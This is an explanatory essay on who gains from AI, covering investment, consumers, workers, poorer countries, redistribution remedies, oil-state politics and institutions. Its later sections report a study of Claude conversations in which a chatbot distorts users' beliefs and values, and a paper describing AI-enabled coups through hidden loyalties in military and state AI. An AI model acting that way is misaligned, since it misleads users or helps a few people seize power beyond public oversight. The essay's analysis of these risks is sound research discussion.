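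Several companies make leading models, but very few others can raise the money to compete with them. According to Stanford HAI, private investors put $344.7 billion into AI companies in 2025. Only 28 of the roughly 5,500 deals exceeded $1 billion, and OpenAI's $40 billion fundraising equalled nearly 12 per cent of that total investment.

Competition can shift the gains from AI companies to their customers. Suppose only one company's model can check a contract reliably, and the company charges a law firm £5 per check although the computing costs 50p. Open-weight models have been lagging roughly four months behind the leading models, so four months later somebody publishes one that does the job equally well. Any company with chips can now run it, so the price falls towards 50p and the law firm keeps the saving. If law firms compete hard enough, their clients get it instead. Nvidia's position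 hardly changes, because the free model needs chips too. Open-weight models therefore limit model makers' profits much more than chipmakers'.

Consumers already gain a lot from generative AI. Stanford HAI reports that by early 2026 Americans were getting about $172 billion a year in value from it beyond what they paid, up from $112 billion the year before. This consumer surplus averages about $500 per American, though people who don't use AI get none of it. Most of the tools are free or nearly free, partly because investors cover losses while companies compete for users. If only two or three companies survive, they may charge more or fill their answers with advertisements.

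Firms that use AI don't expect to pass much of the gain on to customers. Genre and Parpais, of the Banque de France, report on a survey of about 7,000 French firms in early 2026. The firms expected higher productivity and somewhat fewer jobs over the next three years, but no significant fall in their prices. If they are right, most of the gain will go to owners or the remaining staff, though a firm can keep its prices up only while its competitors do the same.

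Employees have received little so far. In 2025 Humlum and Vestergaard estimated that chatbots saved Danish users an average of 3 per cent of their working time, with little effect on wages. For someone earning £40,000, 3 per cent is worth £1,200 a year. Some of that presumably went to employers as extra output, and some to workers as a lighter workload, which doesn't appear in payroll records.

### Rich countries, poor countries and call centres

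Stanford HAI finds that people in richer countries tend to use generative AI more, though with large exceptions. The share of people using it is 61 per cent in Singapore and 54 per cent in the United Arab Emirates, but 28.3 per cent in the United States, which ranks 24th. The US figure was 62 per cent in the American survey mentioned earlier, so the two sources evidently count users differently. Comparisons between countries are therefore safer within one source.

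Investment is far more uneven than use. American companies received $285.9 billion of private AI investment in 2025, which was 83 per cent of the world total and 23 times as much as Chinese companies received. Indian companies received about $4 billion. These figures understate China's spending because they exclude Chinese government funds, which had put an estimated $184 billion into AI companies by 2023.

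A country without its own data centres can still rent AI over the internet, but it has to pay in foreign currency and depends on another government's permission. Language adds to the cost, because AI companies usually charge businesses by the token, a fragment of text, and a sentence in Burmese or Amharic can take several times as many tokens as the same sentence in English. Some of the poorest users therefore pay more to use models that also tend to perform worse in their languages, which have little written material online.

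Countries that sell office services abroad have the most to lose. Suppose a British retailer pays a call centre in Manila £1 million a year. If AI lets each employee handle 15 per cent more calls, the centre needs 13 per cent fewer people for the same work, though lower prices might bring it new customers. If AI later handles all the calls for £200,000 a year, the Philippines loses £1 million of annual export income. The retailer and its customers gain £800,000, and most of the remaining £200,000 goes to companies in the United States. The Philippine government cannot tax these gains to help the people who lost their jobs.

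India has a similar industry, with a larger home market and more programmers. Microsoft has pledged $17.5 billion for AI infrastructure there, and Amazon plans to invest over $35 billion in AI and logistics by 2030, with a target of a million new jobs. However, a finished data centre employs far fewer people than a call centre. But poor countries may have more to gain as users. A chatbot's medical advice may be the only advice available in a village three hours from a clinic, while it adds little for someone who can see a doctor tomorrow.

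### Health, learning, company and control

Better health care is among the clearest benefits outside work. In the Swedish breast-screening trial described earlier, radiologists with AI support found more cancers while doing far fewer readings. Patients gain most from such support where specialists are scarce.

AI help may also weaken the skills of the professionals who use it. Doctors at four Polish endoscopy centres found precancerous growths in 28.4 per cent of colonoscopies before the centres introduced software that highlights possible growths. After the doctors had become used to the software, they found growths in 22.4 per cent of the colonoscopies they did without it. The patients may have differed between the two periods, so this doesn't prove that the doctors lost skill. If they did, the patients harmed will be those examined when the software is down, or in hospitals that can't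 afford it.

Whether AI helps pupils learn depends heavily on how the tool works. In an experiment at a Turkish secondary school, nearly a thousand pupils practised mathematics with or without AI. Pupils with an ordinary chatbot did 48 per cent better during practice than those without AI, but 17 per cent worse in a later exam where no one could use it. A version that gave hints prepared with teachers instead of answers avoided most of this harm. Pupils whose schools can choose and supervise such tools are likely to gain, while those who use a general chatbot unsupervised may learn less than they would have without one.

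AI companions offer conversation to people who have few others to talk to, but those people may also be the most at risk of becoming dependent on the companions. In 2025, researchers from MIT and OpenAI followed 981 adults who used a chatbot for four weeks. The heaviest users ended up lonelier, more dependent on the chatbot and less sociable with other people. The researchers assigned the type of chatbot at random but not the amount of use, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use. Teenagers are a particular concern, and in November 2025 Character.AI, a companion company that several families had sued, stopped letting under-18s have open-ended conversations with its characters.

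Surveillance mostly benefits whoever does the watching. A call-centre manager used to have time to listen to only a few calls a week. A language model can transcribe and score all of them, so employees are monitored on every call. Customers may get politer service, and bullied employees may get evidence of the bullying. But people who can easily find another job can refuse such conditions, so the burden falls mainly on those who can't.

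Biased decisions harm even fewer people. The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare-benefit fraud, and its risk-scoring software treated foreign nationality as a warning sign. The government resigned over this in 2021. A language model that screens claims could cause the same kind of harm, though the Dutch software was not general-purpose AI. A system that decides a million claims with 99 per cent accuracy still gets 10,000 wrong. Automation saves each taxpayer a little money, while a wrongly accused family may lose its home. Because so few families are affected, a survey could still find very high average satisfaction.

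### Comparing the remedies

Governments have several ways to share the gains or compensate the losers.

| Remedy | How it works | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Teaches people an occupation that still needs them | Course fees and living costs during training | Somebody has to predict which occupations will last |
| Wage insurance | Pays part of the difference when someone takes a worse-paid job | £6,000 a year if it covers half of a fall from £40,000 to £28,000 | Useless to people who have never had a job |
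| Tax on capital or computing | Takes part of the owners' gains for public spending | Raises money, but may discourage investment | Companies can move, and most countries host few of them |
| Universal basic income | Pays everyone the same amount without conditions | About a tenth of American output for $12,000 per adult | Needs much higher taxes, and later governments can cut it |
| Public or shared ownership | Gives people dividends from a fund or shares of their own | The price of the shares | Pays little until the fund is very large, and shares can fall |

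Retraining and wage insurance make sense if AI shifts demand from some occupations to others. Carpena and Galle expect such shifts, and want policy to focus on how easily people can move between occupations. A US wage insurance programme for workers over 50 who had lost jobs to foreign competition covered half their loss in pay, up to $10,000 over two years. Wage insurance rewards people for taking a new job quickly. But neither policy fits the problem in the payroll data very well, because a 23-year-old whom nobody has hired has no previous wage to insure and may already have the right degree. A subsidy for firms that hire and train beginners would address that problem more directly, whether AI or remote work caused it.

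Taxes on capital and on computing discourage different things. A tax on profits falls on any successful company, including one that does not use AI. A tax on computing is easier to target, since large data centres are hard to hide, but a hospital that uses AI to read scans would pay the same rate as a company that uses it to generate spam. It also gives companies a reason to build data centres abroad.

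A basic income costs more than any of the others. Paying $1,000 a month to each of the roughly 270 million adults in the United States would cost about $3.24 trillion a year, or about 10 per cent of the country's output of roughly $32 trillion. Federal taxes raise about 17 per cent of output, so they would have to increase by nearly three fifths if the payment replaced no other spending. The net cost is smaller, because someone who receives $12,000 and pays $12,000 more in tax is no worse off. If AI doubled output, the same payment would cost only 5 per cent of it, but people who lived on the payment would fall far behind everyone else. A payment that kept pace with average income would still cost 10 per cent of output.

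A public fund could pay the same amount without higher taxes, but with a return of 4 per cent a year above inflation, it would need $80 trillion, or two and a half times annual output. Norway has built a fund even larger than that relative to its economy by saving oil revenue for decades. Alaska's oil fund is much smaller per resident and paid residents $1,000 each for the whole of 2025. To share in the growth of AI, a fund would also have to invest before that growth happened, so it would lose money if investors had overestimated the growth.

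Each of these remedies covers only people in the country that adopts it. If the United States taxed its AI companies or bought shares in them and paid every American a dividend, the call-centre worker in Manila would get nothing. The Philippine government could hold foreign shares through a fund, as Norway's does, but it would have to find the money while the country's export income was falling.

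## Do institutions still answer to people they no longer need?

A basic income or a public fund protects people only while governments keep paying for it. Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments would have much less reason to serve citizens once AI had made citizens' taxes, labour and military service unnecessary.

Rich democracies spend heavily on pensioners, largely because they vote, even though few of them work and armies don't recruit them. This suggests that institutions can still answer to people they don't need. But pensioners have children who work, and most workers expect to become pensioners, so pensioners have allies whom the state does need. No country has had an electorate in which hardly anyone was needed. The closest available test is a state funded mainly by oil.

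### What oil money does to a government

Political scientists call a country a rentier state if its government gets much of its income from foreign payments that few citizens work to earn. Oil has at times provided more than half of government revenue in countries including Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Libya.

Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, tested the effect on 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. He scored each country's political system from 0 to 10, with 10 the most democratic, and tested whether its fuel exports five years earlier predicted the score. He controlled for income, religion, membership of the OECD (a club of mostly rich countries) and the country's own earlier score. Each extra percentage point of GDP in fuel exports was associated with a score about 0.035 points lower. For Kuwait, whose fuel exports were worth 46 per cent of GDP, that means a score about 1.6 points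 lower. Other minerals had a slightly larger effect per percentage point, which suggests that the effect isn't limited to oil.

Ross describes several ways this could happen. A government with oil money can tax people lightly, so they have less reason to demand a say. It can buy support with jobs and subsidies, or crowd out independent business groups and associations. It can also pay for a larger security force. And growth based on oil may not produce the educated, specialised workforce whose skills give it bargaining power. The link with taxes is the most disputed. The political scientist John Waterbury found that heavy taxation in the Middle East had caused revolts but not demands for democracy.

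### Why a longer history gives a different answer

In 2011 the political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo published a contrary result. They used records going back as far as 1800, so they could observe many countries before and after those countries began to rely on oil or minerals. Countries did not become more authoritarian as their reliance grew, and some tests suggested a small benefit for democracy.

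The two studies make different comparisons. A kingdom might have had an absolute ruler before it found oil and still have one today. Comparing it with a democracy that never found oil would suggest that oil goes with dictatorship, but comparing it with its own past would suggest that oil changed nothing. Ross's main result draws on both kinds of comparison. He reports in a footnote that oil no longer had a statistically significant effect when he used "fixed effects", which compares each country only with itself.

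But the second comparison can miss a real effect. If the kingdom's neighbours all became democracies while oil money kept its ruler in place, comparing the kingdom with its own past would still show no change. Haber and Menaldo tried to account for this by comparing oil countries with countries in the same region without such wealth, and still found no harm. In 2014 Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross replied that two centuries was too long a period to average over. Foreign companies kept much of the profit from oil in poor countries until the 1970s, when governments nationalised the industry. Andersen and Ross found that oil did make dictatorships less likely to democratise after that.

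The claim that has held up best is therefore narrower than the original one. *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, a later review by Ross, concludes that oil wealth makes authoritarian governments more durable. Even this claim has exceptions. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* cites work by the political scientist Thad Dunning finding that Latin American dictatorships with oil were more likely to democratise than those without it. There is much less evidence that oil turns established democracies into dictatorships, although some people would cite Venezuela.

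Norway is the usual example of a democracy that oil did not corrupt. Men and women could both vote by 1913, more than half a century before the first big oil discovery in 1969. In Ross's data, Norway's fuel exports were worth 13 per cent of GDP. By his formula, that would lower its democracy score by about half a point, while OECD membership alone was associated with a gain of nearly one and a half points. But Norway has also kept its state dependent on its citizens. Each year it withdraws from its oil fund only about as much as the fund is expected to earn, and it still taxes wages and purchases heavily and conscripts young men and women. Norway therefore shows that a democracy can survive a great deal of oil money, but it is little evidence of what happens when a state stops needing its citizens.

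### What carries over to AI

AI profits would resemble oil revenue in some ways. A few companies could produce a great deal of taxable income with few employees, and a government could spend the tax revenue on patronage or police. But AI profits would arrive first in countries that are already democracies, where the evidence on oil's political effects is fairly reassuring.

The main difference between oil and AI is that oil replaces only taxpayers. An oil state still needs people to run it and guard it. Iran's last shah had enormous oil revenue and spent much of it on his army, but in late 1978 striking oil workers cut off exports, and in February 1979 the army declared itself neutral and his government fell. AI might replace both the workers and the soldiers, so we could underestimate the danger if we judge it by the history of oil states.

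Unlike oil fields, AI companies can move abroad, so a government that relied on taxing them might become more answerable to them than to voters. Most countries host no leading AI company. Their governments could lose revenue from wage taxes and gain very little in return, which would make them poor rather than independent of their citizens.

### An American budget with less pay to tax

In the 2024 fiscal year the US federal government raised about $4.9 trillion. Personal income tax provided 49 per cent, payroll taxes 35 per cent, corporate tax 11 per cent and everything else 5 per cent. If 70 per cent of personal income tax falls on pay and the rest on investments, pensions and business income, taxes on pay provide $69 of every $100 raised. The table shows what happens if total pay falls, taxes on pay fall in proportion, and taxes on the profits of AI companies and their customers fill the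 gap.

| Source of each $100 | 2024 | Pay falls by half | Pay falls by four fifths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxes on pay | $69 | $35 | $14 |
| Tax on other personal income | $15 | $15 | $15 |
| Taxes on company profits | $11 | $45 | $66 |
| Everything else | $5 | $5 | $5 |

Taxes on profits may replace lost taxes on pay more easily than it seems. Pay and benefits come to about half of American output. If half of that became profit, profits would grow by about 26 per cent of output. Taxing the extra profit at the present federal rate of 21 per cent would raise about 5.5 per cent of output, compared with about 5.9 per cent lost in taxes on pay. The treasury would probably collect a good deal less, because real companies use deductions and move profits abroad. Still, a government could lose half its taxes on pay without a budget crisis, so people might not notice that its position had changed.

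People's political influence doesn't depend directly on how much tax they pay. The lower-earning half of American taxpayers pay only about 3 per cent of federal income tax, yet they still have votes, pensions and public health insurance. A shift in the tax base would matter most if people also lost their leverage as workers and soldiers.

### What public bodies have handed over

In the best-documented cases, AI drafts, sorts or recommends, and a person still signs off on the decision. How much accountability this provides depends on who can challenge the decision.

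In January 2026 Medicare, the American public health insurance for older people, began a trial in six states in which private companies use AI to check whether certain treatments are justified before Medicare pays. The companies receive a share of the money they save. Only a qualified clinician can refuse a request, doctors can resubmit it, and patients can appeal. People seldom use these protections. In the private plans that many Medicare patients choose, patients and doctors appealed against only about 12 per cent of refusals in 2023, according to the health research organisation KFF, and more than 80 per cent of those appeals succeeded.

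In 2023 a judge in Cartagena, Colombia, had to decide whether an insurer could charge fees for an autistic child's treatment. He ruled for the child and included ChatGPT's answers in his ruling. Colombia's Constitutional Court let the ruling stand in 2024 because the judge had reached his conclusion before he consulted the chatbot, but it held that AI may not replace a judge's own reasoning and called for guidelines. The court could examine his use of ChatGPT only because he had disclosed it.

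Legislators don't always disclose that they used AI to write a law. In 2023 the city council of Porto Alegre in Brazil unanimously passed an ordinance about stolen water meters, and the councillor who proposed it revealed only afterwards that ChatGPT had written the text. The council could still repeal the ordinance, and voters could replace the council. In 2025 the cabinet of the United Arab Emirates approved an AI system to help draft laws and track their effects. Officials expected it to speed up lawmaking by up to 70 per cent. The national assembly there only advises, and most residents are foreigners without a vote, so the power to reverse a bad law lies mainly with the rulers who commissioned the system.

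None of these bodies has given up its legal authority. The greater risk for now is that officials stop using it. A ministry could track this by publishing how often its staff reject AI recommendations and how often appeals overturn them. If staff reject only one recommendation in 10,000, either the system is almost always right or staff are not reading the files.

### How often people hand their judgement to a chatbot

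The evidence about individuals is better. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, and the other two co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*.

They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgements aren't authentically her own, or her actions don't fit her values. A transcript rarely shows what someone truly values, so they mostly measured the potential for such harm. If a user suspects that her partner is manipulating her, Claude might confirm it without evidence, tell her what she ought to care about, or write the break-up message she then sends word for word. One model filtered out irrelevant conversations such as routine coding, and a stronger one graded the rest from "none"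 to "severe". On a test set, more than 95 per cent of its grades were within one level of a human's.

Severe cases were rare. Anthropic estimates that about 1 conversation in 1,300 had severe potential to distort beliefs, 1 in 2,100 to distort value judgements and 1 in 6,000 to distort actions. A chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would therefore have about 76,000 a day with severe potential to distort beliefs. Mild cases were far more common, at between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations for each type. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for harm, compared with under 1 per cent of those about software.

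The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had happened, such as a user who acted on a false belief or regretted a message. They found such signs for distorted beliefs in 0.048 per cent of conversations and for distorted actions in 0.018 per cent. These figures are probably underestimates, because someone who regrets a message may never return to tell the chatbot.

In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for harm got a higher share of thumbs-up than average. Ratings fell below average when users appeared to have acted against their own values or judgement. But people who had apparently adopted false beliefs gave higher ratings than average, presumably because they didn't know the beliefs were false. A company that trained its chatbot simply to please users could therefore make the problem worse. The share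 of conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm also rose between late 2024 and late 2025, though the kind of people who leave ratings may have changed.

None of this measures whether institutions answer to people. For privacy reasons, Sharma and colleagues could analyse only single conversations, and their definition deliberately leaves out a person's circumstances. A citizen who understands her situation and acts on her values by writing to a ministry would count as empowered even if nobody there read her letter. The sample also covers only consumer use of one chatbot, so it would miss a welfare office that uses AI through its own software. The study is still relevant to one part of the larger argument, because voters who rely on a chatbot for their views on what is true and what matters would struggle to notice that their government had stopped responding to them.

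### Rule by a few people

An institution's leaders could also benefit if it no longer depends on people and its AI systems do exactly what they are told. A president who wanted to stay in office illegally would no longer need the help of soldiers and officials, who might refuse.

In December 2024 the South Korean president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Members got past the troops and voted within hours to end martial law. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office the following April, it said the vote had happened quickly partly because citizens resisted and soldiers and police carried out their orders half-heartedly. Autonomous drones might have carried out the same orders in full.

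A ruler who needs fewer people has less reason to govern well. In *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues argue that leaders reward whichever supporters they need to stay in power. Suppose a ruler has $10 billion to spend on them. If he needs a million supporters, that is $10,000 each, and he may do better to build roads and hospitals that they all use. If he needs a thousand, he can give each of them $10 million instead of funding public services.

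*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson and colleagues at the research organisation Forethought, describes three ways to seize power using AI. A head of government could replace officials and soldiers with AI loyal to him. Someone could build a hidden loyalty into systems that the army and the civil service later adopt. Or a small group, perhaps inside an AI company, could have sole access to systems far better than anyone else's at strategy and cyberattack. Better alignment, in the narrow sense of obedience, would not prevent any of these and would make the first easier.

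A would-be dictator still needs many people, because AI can't yet repair a power line or control a street. But he only has to replace the people most likely to refuse his orders. One remedy is to build AI that refuses too, so that a military system rejects a clearly unlawful order as a good soldier should. That would restore part of the check that human refusal provided, but it would also give great power to whoever defines "unlawful", and it conflicts with the aim of keeping AI under human command. It seems safer for legislatures and courts to set those rules in public than to leave them to a defence ministry or an AI company.

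### How much the safeguards can bear

A constitution is strong as long as officials expect one another to obey it. South Korea's worked because members of parliament, judges and soldiers all acted on it within a few months. A constitution would be weaker if the executive controlled automated forces that no other branch could stop. Voters can remove a government through elections even if they have no economic leverage, but elections have the same limit, because somebody has to make the losing government leave.

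Rights of appeal help individuals more than they correct systems. From 2015 Australia's government used a crude automated calculation, known as Robodebt, to demand repayments from welfare recipients. In 2017 a tribunal member ruled in several cases that the method had no legal basis. The government didn't challenge the rulings, so they stayed unpublished, and it kept using the method on other people until late 2019. European data-protection law goes further and generally forbids fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects. In 2023 the EU's highest court held that this ban can cover a credit score if the bank relies heavily on it, so adding a token human signature may not be enough to avoid the ban.

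*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) is more pessimistic. In its simulation, procedures for contesting AI decisions delay an irreversible loss of human capacity from 15–20 years to 25–35 years but never prevent it. The simulation is based on Sahoo's assumptions about how institutions decay, not on data from any institution, so it illustrates the worry but isn't evidence for it.

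Citizens can use AI as well. From 2016, volunteers in Brazil ran software that searched politicians' expense claims for suspicious meals and travel and posted its findings online. Some politicians repaid the money. Other projects use language models to help groups of citizens find common ground. *AI and Democratic Publics* (Farrell and Han, 2025) argues that these projects put too much faith in brief discussion among randomly chosen people. It argues that democracy depends on lasting organisations such as parties, unions and patients' groups, whose members bargain with opponents because they know they will meet again. An AI tool that finds a false expense claim is of little use if nobody is organised to act on it.

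One example is a formula for deciding which Americans receive donated kidneys. Doctors and scientists dominated the debate at first, but patients and donors' families won a place in it. After ten years of argument, they reached a compromise that most of them could accept. This seems to be only partial evidence that institutions listen to people they don't need. Patients who need dialysis have little economic power, but a transplant system can't work without donors, whose families also took part.
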